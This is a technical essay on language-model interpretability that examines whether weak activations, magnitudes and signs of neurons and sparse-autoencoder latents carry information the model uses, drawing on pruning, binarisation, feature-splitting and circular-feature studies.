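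A third test used predicted strengths. The researchers removed a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then inserted activations simulated from its description. The measure is

recovery = (L_ablated − L_simulated) / (L_ablated − L_ceiling)

where L_ablated is the loss without the neuron, L_simulated is the loss with the simulated activations in its place, and L_ceiling is the loss after the best restoration achievable. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that were restorable, a simulation that brought back 0.0058 would score 73%. This is the figure they report, for simulations in the high-activation range.

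The 73% figure is more informative than a correlation because it measures whether the description captures the parts of the neuron's behaviour that the model depends on. But it doesn't distinguish between predicting when the neuron fires and predicting how strongly. A cruder simulator that inserted the neuron's average strong activation on the right tokens might also undo much of the damage. Comparing the two would show how much the predicted strengths contributed.

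The 95% is easier to achieve than it may appear, because random text rarely resembles the text on which a neuron fires. Quirke and colleagues found a latent that had perfect scores with a label about the word "search" and its variants, even though it didn't fire on some instances of "search" in the same passages. Random comparison passages had not exposed the gap. Accuracy in a balanced test is also a poor guide to performance on rare events. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in both directions. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995.

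The pruning result partly depends on the model. inneratom-ai allowed loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%, compared with the 7.8% that Goodfire kept. The number of neurons kept per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest to about 286,000 in the largest. In Goodfire's model, the share kept is about 18% if the shared expert's neurons are also counted, but ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%. So weak activations seem to be less important than strong ones in every model tested, but the share of neurons that must be kept varies several-fold.

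"Weak" also has two meanings in these results. The pruning experiment ranks each neuron against the others on the same token, while the percentiles rank an activation against the same neuron's other activations. A neuron whose activations are usually small could have one at its own 99th percentile and still not rank in the top 320 for that token.

### Interference, or many small contributions

Weak activations may be interference from strongly active features, in which case ignoring them loses nothing. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, define interference in a model's weights as interactions that are irrelevant or harmful to its behaviour. By the same standard, removing activations that are pure interference should leave the loss unchanged or reduce it. Goodfire's intervention raised the loss, which suggests at least some of the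 removed activations were useful. Zeroing a neuron's weak activations can also do damage by removing its average contribution, so the 2.9% isn't a clean measure of the information in them. Replacing each weak activation with that neuron's average weak value would be a better test.

Alternatively, weak activations may be small individually but necessary together. Goodfire's rule removes 3,776 activations per layer on each token. Suppose each one changes a quantity that a later layer uses by 0.01, while a strong activation changes it by 1. If the signs of the small changes are random, they mostly cancel and typically total about 0.6, but if they all have the same sign, they total about 38. Removing any one of them would change almost nothing in either case, so ablating neurons one at a time can't distinguish the two.

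A modest rise in loss when all the weak activations are removed at once is evidence against the extreme view that together they outweigh the strong ones on ordinary text. It is compatible with a milder view, that most weak activations are interference but a minority have some combined effect. The Gemma results fit this milder view better than the claim that everything outside the top few percent is noise.

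Weak activations could also reflect a broader version of the concept that strong ones represent. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's essay that Goodfire's paper accompanies, describes a neuron that responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In both cases, the weak activations seem to be for related things rather than noise or an unrelated second meaning, and the strength indicates how closely the text matches the concept. Calling the neuron "on" for both the Titanic and a steam engine loses this information. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function, but he notes that the figure depends on how far into the weak activations one looks.

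A feature may also have the same effect on the output in contexts that look unrelated. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that fires on a question about password-cracking software and on one about the author of a Gospel, and promotes the word "John" in both cases. The docstring latent's weak activations might likewise have a consistent effect, because the latent adds the same direction to the reconstruction in every context, only less of it when it fires weakly. We can't tell from a list of the passages it fires on whether the model uses that smaller amount.

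### What a small average rise in loss can hide

The loss in the pruning experiment is an average over tokens, so very different patterns of damage can produce the same loss. Suppose the model's original loss was 2 nats per token, so that the 2.9% increase is 0.058 nats. The loss could have risen by 0.058 on every token, which is hardly noticeable, or by 5.8 on one token in a hundred and not at all on the rest. A rise of 5.8 nats divides the probability of the correct token by about 330, enough to lower it from 90% to below 0.3%.

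Rarer failures are even harder to see. If the loss on every token in one document out of 10,000 rose by 5.8 nats, the average loss would rise by 0.00058 nats, or 0.03%. An intervention could ruin the model's handling of some unusual kind of request and stay far below a 2.9% limit on the increase in average loss.

In practice, two interventions can raise a model's average loss by the same amount but damage different abilities. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (2026), researchers zeroed only the negative inputs to the activation functions of a small set of neurons, which made the model much worse at grammar tests. As a control, they did the same to many more neurons of another kind, choosing the number so that perplexity, a measure of average loss, rose by the same amount. The control left grammar largely intact but did more harm on other benchmarks.

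testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes the related objection that Goodfire's conclusions depend on the texts tested. The post suggests trying the methods on jailbreaks, gibberish, glitch tokens (tokens that provoke bizarre behaviour) and patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt. These are reasonable choices, because people often want interpretability most when a model is in an unfamiliar situation. A direct test would prune the weak activations on such inputs and report the worst cases along with the average. None of this shows that weak activations do matter on rare inputs, only that the 2.9% can't rule it out.

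### Strong activations still vary

If weak activations turn out to be negligible, researchers could raise the threshold for "on" to exclude them. For the docstring latent, counting only the top seven deciles of activations as "on" would make the label much more reliable, which would improve the descriptive claim that the label fits whenever the feature is on.

Evidence that weak activations can be discarded wouldn't establish that all "on" values are interchangeable. If the threshold for the bridge latent were 3, activations of 3.1 and 6.0 would both count as strong, but the 6.0 would add almost twice as much to the reconstruction. Goodfire's pruning doesn't test this difference, because it set the weak activations to zero and kept the exact values of the strong ones. In that respect it resembles a JumpReLU or TopK encoder.

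The other results are some evidence against treating all strong activations as a single "on" value. Tigges and colleagues summarise them as "the stronger a firing, the more the model depends on it", which describes a gradient. Their synthetic texts also activated neurons more strongly than anything in the corpus did, so the neurons had not reached a ceiling that could serve as the "on" value. However, neither result shows how much the model's output changes between one strong activation and another. An experiment could test this by keeping the same 320 neurons on each token but replacing each one's activation with its average strong value. If the loss barely rose any further, treating those neurons as on or off would be nearly enough, at least on average and on the texts tested.

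## What is lost when activations are forced to zero or one

Binarisation forces latents to be on or off by replacing each activation with one of two fixed values, usually zero and one, depending on whether it exceeds a threshold. If the network works as well afterwards, the exact magnitudes are unnecessary for its performance. How much information binarisation removes depends on how often the latent is on.

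### How much information the magnitude carries

Suppose a latent is on for a share p of tokens. Learning whether it is on for a given token provides, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The magnitude adds information only when the latent is on, so the total is

H(p) + p × (entropy of the magnitude when on)

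If the magnitude has eight equally likely levels, its entropy is 3 bits.

| Share of tokens on which the latent is on | Bits in the on/off state | Bits in the magnitude | Magnitude's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 2.70 | 85% |

Most of the information in a rare latent is in whether it is on, because its being on is already surprising. If a latent is almost always on, nearly all the information is in its magnitude.

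The choice of eight levels is arbitrary, and doubling the number of levels adds p bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues stored SAE activations in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. If those levels were equally likely, the magnitude of a latent with p = 0.01 would carry 0.08 bits, about as much as its on/off state.

If an SAE turns on 32 of its 32,768 latents for each token, there are about 2³⁶² possible combinations, so knowing which latents are on could provide up to 362 bits. Recording the magnitude of each active latent at one of eight levels would add at most 96 bits. Binarising the activations would therefore preserve most of the SAE's information capacity.

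However, losing information matters only if later layers use it. The attention head that reads the list depth in the bracket circuit, for example, responds almost identically to all values far above its threshold. Bits also don't measure how large an error is. Replacing the Golden Gate Bridge latent's two values, 0.3 and 6.0, with their average would still cause 45% as much squared error as deleting the latent. Whether the model can tolerate such errors has to be tested.

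### Binary transcoders

Quirke and colleagues trained both binary SAEs and binary transcoders. The SAEs compute

x̂ = W_dec Binarise[TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)] + b_dec

After TopK, Binarise sets every positive value to 1 and everything else to 0. The magnitudes still help determine which latents pass TopK, but the decoder never receives them, so a latent adds the same vector every time it is on.

Forcing activations to zero or one makes training harder. Gradient descent estimates how a small change in each value would affect the error, but a step function is flat everywhere except at the jump, so the estimate is zero almost everywhere. Quirke and colleagues used a straight-through estimator, which keeps the step when computing the output but calculates gradients as if the step were a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. They found that training was more stable when the sigmoid had a temperature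 of 2, which stretches the curve. At a pre-activation of 6, this raises the slope from about 0.0025 to 0.023, so latents far above the threshold still get some training signal.

Most of their experiments used skip-transcoders, which add a linear path from the input straight to the output. This path is continuous and can carry graded information around the binary latents, so the results show how well binary latents perform when combined with a continuous path.

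The researchers trained each type of coder (their term for both SAEs and transcoders) for SmolLM2-135M three times with different random seeds, at several values of k. Replacing the original activations with the coder's output raised the language model's loss more for binary coders than for continuous ones. The researchers also had Llama 3.1 write and score labels for 400 latents per coder. On fuzzing, which tests whether a label picks out the tokens on which a latent fires, binary transcoders matched or beat continuous ones at every layer and k.

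That comparison gives every latent equal weight. With latents weighted by how often they fire, binary transcoders often scored worse than continuous ones, because a small group of latents fired extremely often and had low scores. At layer 9, the most frequent latent in the binary transcoder fired on more than half of all tokens, with no interpretable pattern. No latent in the continuous transcoder fired on more than 10%, the cut-off that *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses for calling a latent dense.

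A single latent of this kind can change the weighted average a lot. Suppose 99 latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.85, and one fires on half of all tokens and scores 0.40. The unweighted average is 0.85, but the weighted average is 0.47. The unweighted average is more useful to someone who picks a latent at random and wants to know what it represents, while the weighted average is more useful to someone who looks at a token and wants to know what all its active latents mean.

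The uninterpretable latents can't be ignored. Quirke and colleagues sorted the latents of a binary transcoder by fuzzing score, divided them into groups with about the same total number of firings, and removed one group at a time. Removing each group had nearly the same effect on the language model's loss, except for two groups with very high scores, which appeared to matter more.

### Where the lost information might go

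Quirke and colleagues suggest that the binary transcoder moves information usually stored in weak activations into the high-frequency latents. They didn't test this directly, but one could check whether the high-frequency latents of a binary transcoder predict the weak activations of a continuous transcoder trained on the same layer.

A need to store more bits does not by itself explain the high-frequency latents. A binary latent that is on for 1% of tokens carries about 8 bits per firing, while one that is on for half of them carries only 2. Since TopK limits how many latents can fire on each token, a coder would store the most bits by spreading its firings evenly over many rare latents. The high-frequency latents may still reduce squared error, for example by approximating a direction that varies a lot on ordinary text.

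They could also be a side effect of imperfect training. Quirke and colleagues note that some of their coders had many dead latents, which never fire. With k = 32, latents fire about 0.1% of the time on average if 32,768 are in use, but about 1% if only a tenth are. Binary SAEs were especially difficult to train. Nearly all of their latents went unused with Adam, a standard optimiser, so the researchers switched to schedule-free Signum.

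The experiment on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B gives another reason to doubt that the problem is inherent in binary latents. The binary transcoder still scored higher after weighting by frequency, with 0.801 against 0.658 on fuzzing and 0.702 against 0.670 on detection. (Without weighting, the fuzzing scores were 0.880 and 0.779.) This was a single run with one seed, so the advantage could partly be luck. The experiment also used Signum, while most coders on the smaller model used Adam, so the comparison between the two models involves more than size. Still, the claim that binarisation brings no net gain in interpretability rests on the 135M model.

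### How useful the binary latents are to a classifier

Quirke and colleagues also ran a sparse-probing test on the 135M model, which measures how well small classifiers can detect concepts using only a few latents. A high score means individual latents match the concepts well. Some of the coders had extra fine-tuning so that inserting them would change the language model's predictions less.

| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned | Binary, Gumbel variant |
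|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 | 69.5 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 | 68.7 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 | 76.8 |

In the paper's results, binary coders were ahead at layers 9, 18 and 27 and about five points behind at layer 0, both with and without fine-tuning. This doesn't match the paper's text, which describes them as worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards.

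The ordinary binary coder's weak result at layer 0 seems to come from how it selects its latents or learns, rather than from graded information there that binary latents can't represent. The Gumbel variant is also binary, and it matched the continuous coder at that layer. It divides the latents into k groups, turns on the largest in each, and uses a different gradient estimator from the ordinary binary coder.

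Latents score well on the test if they separate texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. The test doesn't measure whether the latents preserve enough information to run the language model, and binary coders did worse at that.

### An autoencoder trained to minimise entropy

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that binarisation loses little. Its autoencoder turns a latent on whenever the latent's pre-activation is at least zero, with no limit on how many can be on at once. To keep the latents sparse, the training objective penalises the entropy of their on/off states across a batch of 512 activation vectors. It also penalises correlations between latents, so that they don't duplicate each other. These penalties take little compute with binary values, because a latent's entropy depends only on the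 share of the batch for which it is on.

The researchers trained the autoencoder on Llama 3.2 1B and 3B and compared its reconstruction error with that of several continuous alternatives. These are the figures for the two simplest.

| Model and layer | Binary autoencoder | TopK SAE | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 5 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 1B, layer 9 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
| 1B, layer 11 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
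| 1B, layer 14 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00003 |
| 3B, layer 20 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.006 |

The TopK SAE had a lower reconstruction error than the binary autoencoder in all five settings, by 20–50%, and at layer 14 the ReLU SAE's error was more than a thousand times lower. Cho and colleagues see no significant difference between the binary autoencoder and the baselines, which seems too generous to the binary autoencoder. It did reconstruct better than a gated SAE at layers 5 and 9, but that SAE may have trained badly, since it had only 17 active features at layer 5 and 100 at layer 9.

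Another of their experiments measures the effect of additional levels more directly. They grouped the binary units and read each group as a binary number, so a latent could take four values with two bits and sixteen with four, while the number of decoder directions stayed fixed. At layer 11 of the 1B model, the reconstruction error fell from 0.0110 with one bit to 0.0077 with two, 0.0070 with three and 0.0066 with four. The second bit provided three quarters of the total improvement. If this pattern holds more widely, a few levels of magnitude would recover much of what binarisation loses. However, the extra bits also gave the encoder more parameters, which may account for some of the improvement.

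Several differences could explain why Cho and colleagues found less harm from binary activations than Quirke and colleagues did. Quirke's binary coders used a fixed number of latents for each token, whereas Cho's could turn on as many as they needed and combine several to approximate one graded quantity. Cho's autoencoder also rebuilds the residual stream, while Quirke's transcoders predict an MLP's output from its input. Finally, Cho and colleagues compare reconstruction errors, while Quirke and colleagues compare the language model's loss with the coder in place. A small reconstruction error can raise that loss a lot if it affects something the model relies on.

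The papers also disagree about high-frequency latents. Cho and colleagues report that their entropy penalty suppresses them, which would mean that binarisation doesn't inevitably produce them. But their measure of activity could make a latent that is on almost everywhere look sparse. They rank binary latents by "burstiness", which is high when a latent's state is far from its average, so a latent that is on for 99% of tokens counts as strongly active when it is off.

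The binary autoencoder's features had a lower average interpretability score than the TopK SAE's in all five settings. At layer 11, the binary autoencoder averaged 0.360 and the TopK SAE 0.440, although the binary autoencoder had more active features (5,464 compared with 3,417). Cho and colleagues attribute the lower scores to complex features that are hard to describe in words. They also suggest that the autoencoder splits continuous attributes, such as colour values, into several binary features.

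### Binarising a model's own circuits

An SAE or a transcoder is a stand-in for part of a language model, so a binary one may fail because it is a poor stand-in. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a more direct test, in which OpenAI's researchers binarised the nodes of the model itself. They inserted a step function at every node of each circuit they had extracted:

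ψ₀(x) = ℓ if x < (ℓ + r)/2, and r otherwise

Each node has its own low value ℓ and high value r, so "off" need not mean zero. To choose the initial values, the researchers tried thresholds one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way between the node's smallest and largest activations. For each threshold, they set ℓ and r to the averages of the activations below and above it, then kept the pair that reduced performance least. If a node's activations were 0, 0, 1, 7 and 8, the middle threshold would be 4, giving ℓ = 0.33 and r = 7.5.

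The step was introduced gradually during training. At first the function left activations unchanged, and then it became an increasingly steep sigmoid until only two values remained. The parameter controlling this change was (1 − progress)⁵, which fell to about 0.03 by halfway through training.

The circuits could often, but not always, still do their tasks after their activations were binarised. The results were noisy, but models tended to be easier to binarise if they had more total parameters for the same number of nonzero weights, or more nonzero weights for the same total. The second trend is surprising because more nonzero weights also make circuits larger and, by the paper's main measure, less interpretable.

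Success in this test is strong evidence that two values per node are enough for a task. It is weaker evidence that the original circuit treated all "on" values as equivalent, because the training could adjust the circuit to work with two values. The interchange test does not adjust the circuit, and the paper reports that its models pass that part of causal scrubbing only on some tasks. The tasks also suit binarisation, since the final answer is a choice between two options. Even so, some nodes were hard to binarise, including the one with three meaningful levels and the attention keys that grow with position.

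### Whether polysemanticity can be eliminated

Quirke and colleagues tried to remove one source of polysemanticity, the weak activations that occur in unrelated contexts, as in the docstring latent. Uninterpretable high-frequency latents then appeared. The researchers infer that some polysemanticity may be impossible to remove: "try to remove it, and it gets pushed somewhere else". If so, they argue, trying to decompose a network completely into interpretable features is misguided. They connect this to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's view that the mind is not built from logical atoms. They say they suspect this but can't prove it.

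The paper's proposal for future work suggests a different explanation. It recommends coders that mix binary and continuous latents, because some concepts are best expressed as continuous values. Suppose a feature represents only how angry a character is. It has one meaning, but a single binary latent can't represent the degree of anger. The coder must then lose that information or spread it over other latents, some of which may be hard to interpret. Uninterpretable latents could therefore appear even if the original feature was not polysemantic.

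A mixed coder, which gives continuous values only to the features that need them, could help distinguish these explanations. If it eliminated the high-frequency latents and each continuous latent kept one meaning across its range, the problem would be the binary format. If the unrelated weak activations came back, there would be a stronger case that they cannot be eliminated. The researchers suggest letting the data determine which latents are continuous, instead of fixing the proportion before training.

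A theoretical result supports a weaker version of their claim. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* that reducing an SAE's polysemanticity can never improve the best achievable combination of sparsity and reconstruction, and may worsen it. How much it worsens depends on how often concepts occur together. Suppose concepts A and B always appear together, on half of all tokens. One latent with direction A + B can reconstruct both perfectly with an average of 0.5 active latents per token. Two separate latents need an average of 1 to do the same. If only one latent could be active per token, they could represent only A or B, leaving a squared error of 1 whenever the pair appeared.

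In this example, using separate latents carries a larger penalty but is still possible. Mencattini and colleagues also show that the extra penalty can be zero for some data. Their toy model assumes that activations are sums of distinct concepts, each simply on or off, so there are no magnitudes to lose. The SAE mixes concepts even though these activations decompose cleanly, so finding polysemantic latents in an SAE doesn't establish that polysemanticity is an unavoidable property of the activations. Because the toy model makes strong simplifying assumptions, including that concepts have directions at right angles, it can't be used to estimate how large the penalty is in a real language model.

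The scores used to detect polysemanticity are also uncertain. Mencattini and colleagues derived conditions that any valid measure should satisfy and checked existing measures against them on SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2. No widely used measure clearly passed, and automated scoring of labels, which Quirke and colleagues used, did worse than much simpler measures. A low score might mean that a latent mixes several concepts, or only that its one function is hard to describe from text examples.

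Research suggests that polysemanticity can be greatly reduced, at least in vision models. *DUNE* (2026) splits a polysemantic unit into subunits for separate concepts, which add up to the original unit. In tests on the vision model DINOv2, this made the units more monosemantic without changing the network's function, but left more units to describe. Cammarata reports that the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, had almost no easily interpretable neurons. After changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easily interpretable. In this case, much of the apparent polysemanticity came from the network's design.

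The evidence from language models is less complete. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron may respond to unrelated things on different occasions and still have a single meaning each time. Tigges and colleagues conclude that most neurons have one dominant role but some are genuinely polysemantic. These results make it unlikely that polysemanticity is pervasive enough to rule out interpreting neurons, but they don't show whether a complete decomposition is possible.

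## How one graded or signed quantity becomes several features

Several binary latents together can show how angry a character is, which a single one can't. Suppose people rate a character's anger from 0 to 10, and four latents switch on at ratings above 2, 4, 6 and 8 respectively.

| Anger | Above 2 | Above 4 | Above 6 | Above 8 | Latents on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off | 0 |
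| 3 | on | off | off | off | 1 |
| 5 | on | on | off | off | 2 |
| 7 | on | on | on | off | 3 |
| 9 | on | on | on | on | 4 |

The number of latents that are on, from zero to four, distinguishes five levels of anger. If each latent adds 2 to an estimate that starts at 1, the possible estimates are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. These estimates account for 96% of the variance in ratings spread evenly between 0 and 10, compared with 75% for the best single threshold. Five equally likely levels carry 2.3 bits of information, although no single latent carries more than 0.97 bits.

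The best defence of the on/off reading is that a list of which latents are on may preserve a quantity's size, even if the model relies on that size. But this holds only if the four latents are read together. Someone who looks only at the "above 2" latent and reports that "the anger feature is on" can't distinguish irritation from fury.

Four latents can also divide the scale into bands, with one latent on between 2 and 4, another between 4 and 6, and so on. On average, 0.8 latents are then on instead of 2, so a penalty on the number of active latents favours bands. But a band latent is more misleading when read alone, because the latent for mild anger switches off both when the character calms down and when she becomes furious.

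### Why larger SAEs split features

Larger SAEs tend to have several latents where smaller ones have one. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. They trained SAEs of different sizes on a small one-layer transformer. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

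One of the three latents fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third followed no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. It seemed to detect base64 that encodes ordinary text. These look like real subtypes, and the digit latent also promotes digits in the output much less than the letter latent does, because the tokeniser would have merged two adjacent digits into one token.

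Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of narrow features, which a small SAE summarises with broader ones. They also suggested that some features might be continuous families, with no unique description as a finite list of latents. An SAE could then keep splitting such a feature as it was given more latents.

Splitting a graded quantity into several latents doesn't always help a larger SAE. If greater anger only lengthens the activation along one direction, a single continuous latent can reproduce every level. Splitting helps when the direction turns as the quantity increases, as it might between annoyance and fury. Suppose it turns through 40° across the range. One latent pointing at the middle leaves up to 12% of the squared length unexplained, two well-placed latents leave up to 3%, and four leave less than 1%, with only one latent on at a time. Each latent represents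 a slice of the range, and the boundaries between slices depend on how many latents the SAE has.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that, on toy data arranged in a circle, SAEs could slightly reduce their total loss by covering the circle with more latents, each active less often.

The sparsity penalty can also favor splits that don't correspond to real subtypes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a case in which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two. To see how this can happen, suppose two features at right angles have magnitudes of 3 and 4 on some token. Separate latents for them add 7 to an L1 penalty, but one latent pointing along their sum adds only 5, the length of the combined vector. With 1,000 random directions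 in that plane, one will almost always be close to the mixture. The ratio of the two magnitudes would then determine which latent is on, and a researcher might mistake that latent for a separate feature.

Training doesn't always break features up in this way. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that an SAE can recover features stably if, roughly, the others can still reach the extremes of their ranges when one is off. Anger and swearing would meet this condition if calm characters sometimes swore as heavily as angry ones. If only angry characters swore heavily, the best dictionary might mix the two features.

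### What splitting does to a single latent

A researcher who examines latents one at a time may underestimate a feature that is split across several. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of a chatbot's personas, looked for latents that fire consistently on particular words. Requiring a latent to fire in almost every sample would have excluded latents that each cover only part of a feature. In earlier measurements, the average number of latents per feature ranged from about 1.5 to 3, so the study assumed 2.5 and lowered the requirement for some words to 1/2.5, or 40% of samples.

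Splitting can also make each latent's effect look small. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses a model's weights to calculate how strongly a latent's direction would affect an attention head. If four latents each add a quarter of a feature's vector, each produces a quarter of the attention score. All four could fall below the threshold for having a function, even though the whole feature would pass. The paper suggests this as one reason a smaller share of latents passed its tests in Llama-3.1-8B.

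*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, feature absorption, in which a narrow latent stops a broader one from firing. An SAE's general anger latent might be off on the most furious passages because a "fury" latent covers them, so someone who read "off" as "no anger" would make the largest errors on those passages.

### Weekdays on a circle

Some features need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Months also form a circle.

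The researchers tested whether such a circle was a combination of simpler features. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can separate it into statistically independent quantities, such as latitude and longitude, or into features that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. In the weekday activations, the two coordinates shared at least 0.95 bits of information under every rotation, so they weren't independent. No narrow band around a straight line contained more than 48% of the points, a lower share than in typical groups of latents. Both results suggest that the circle is a single two-dimensional feature.

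The sparsity penalty leads an SAE to use many latents for the circle. With only two latents, one for each axis, both would usually have to be on to specify a day. A latent that points toward Tuesday can specify that day by itself. Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping latents with similar directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time.

Recording only which latents in the group are active preserves the day, because each latent corresponds to a different angle, but it discards the distance from the circle's centre, which Engels and colleagues associate with "intensity". Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that the models use these circles in calculations such as finding the day two days after Monday. That calculation depends on the angle, so a list of active latents may be enough for it.

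The on/off reading works less well between the days. Engels and colleagues also found that the circle respects a continuous notion of time. If seven latents are evenly spaced around it, representing a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday with only one of the two neighbouring latents leaves 19% of the squared length unexplained. Using both removes the error, but their relative magnitudes then specify how close the point is to Tuesday, while an on/off record shows only that it lies between the two days.

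*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examined how SAEs represent such circles and other curved surfaces, known as manifolds. Each latent reconstructed a local patch, and together the patches covered the surface. The paper concludes that only the whole group of latents has geometric meaning. The patches depended on the type of SAE. TopK SAEs separated points by angle, while SAEs with an L1 penalty separated them along straight boundaries. At least some of the boundaries must therefore come from the SAE rather than the language model.

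Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, describe latents that can represent curved shapes more directly. Each latent multiplies two weighted sums of the activation vector:

f = (l · x)(r · x)

Combinations of these latents can describe circles, cones and other quadratic shapes. The latents can be negative and have no sharp boundary between on and off, so anyone reading them as on or off would have to choose one. But a single latent can't distinguish x from −x, because reversing x changes the sign of both sums and leaves their product the same. A single latent would therefore represent a quantity poorly if its sign matters.

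### Quantities with two directions

Some quantities can depart from normal in two directions. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". An ordinary SAE can't represent both with one latent, because its activations can't be negative. If z is the deviation from normal pressure, the SAE needs two latents with opposite directions:

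high = max(z, 0)

low = max(−z, 0)

The original quantity is high − low, so the pair preserves it exactly. Reading both latents as on or off still distinguishes pressure that is too high, too low or normal. But someone watching only the "high" latent would record "off" for both normal and dangerously low pressure. Similar antipodal pairs occur among latents that are active most of the time.

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that SAEs can be sparse without restricting activations to be non-negative. They derived the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders from a standard method for finding sparse representations, and in each derivation this restriction is a separate condition. Removing it from TopK gives AbsTopK, which keeps the k activations furthest from zero, whatever their sign. If four latents have pre-activations of 5, 1, 0.5 and −4, and k is 2, TopK keeps 5 and 1 while AbsTopK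 keeps 5 and −4.

Zhu and colleagues tested one AbsTopK latent on pairs of sentences that differed only in using "man" or "woman". The latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". A person describing such a latent has to report its sign, because calling it "on" whenever it is far from zero would not distinguish the two words. Across four language models, AbsTopK also reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU.

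The SAE designed by Wieciech and colleagues also has signed latents. Its gate has three outcomes, positive, negative and off, and a separate calculation supplies the magnitude. They worked out how many latents this could save. Suppose an ordinary SAE needs H latents, one for each feature, and a share p of the features belong to opposite pairs. The unpaired features still need (1 − p)H latents, but the paired ones now need only pH/2. The total is

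H± = (1 − p)H + pH/2 = H(1 − p/2)

With signed latents, an SAE that needed 32,768 latents would need 28,672 if a quarter of its features were paired, and 16,384 if all of them were. Each signed latent has four extra parameters. In the models studied, which have activation vectors of 2,048 entries, signed latents save more parameters than they add once more than about 0.4% of features are paired.

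The researchers trained these SAEs on Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. Depending on the model, the layer's component and the SAE's width, between 3.9% and 76.7% of latents had substantial activations of both signs. Wieciech and colleagues treat this share as a lower bound on p. That seems too strong, because the share could include latents whose two signs don't have opposite meanings. A latent could represent high pressure with one sign and something unrelated with the other.

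In three of six settings, Wieciech and colleagues found that a signed SAE with 16,384 latents reconstructed activations at least as well as an ordinary Gated SAE with 32,768, at every level of sparsity they could compare. In the other three, it explained at most 0.8 percentage points less variance. Dead latents may account for some of this success. In the three settings where the signed SAE did at least as well, the share of dead latents was 35 to 62 percentage points higher in the larger SAE, so much of its width was unused. They also caution that better reconstruction doesn't establish that the latents are easier to interpret.

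### Neurons that add or subtract

Neurons in many recent language models can also be negative. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, g and u, and its activation is

a = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is close to zero when g is very negative and close to g when g is large, so g acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the activation has the same sign as u. As Shone and Dunlap explain, the neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector, w, to the residual stream. Activations of 2 and −2 therefore add 2w and −2w, which have opposite direct effects on the output.

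The neuron that promotes "John" for both password-cracking software and a Gospel's author does so by subtracting a multiple of w. Shone and Dunlap found that its activations are always negative when its gate is open. If "on" means above zero, an on/off record would count this neuron as off whenever it promotes "John". Someone who looked up the words that w promotes would find words that the neuron suppresses.

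Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, counting a neuron's two signs as separate poles so that each can have a different job. The estimate comes from preliminary audits of one model, Qwen3-32B, in which about 7% of poles had two related jobs and 2–4% were not yet understood. The figures also depend on what counts as one job, such as whether similar idioms in two languages are counted together.

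A neuron can have one role at each pole, and the two roles can be unrelated. If the 90% were spread at random, about 81% of neurons would have one main role at each pole, but the estimate doesn't show how many of those pairs of roles are opposites. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence at both extremes of their range, which is another reason to interpret the poles separately. The estimate therefore supports describing a neuron as positive, negative or off, rather than just on or off.

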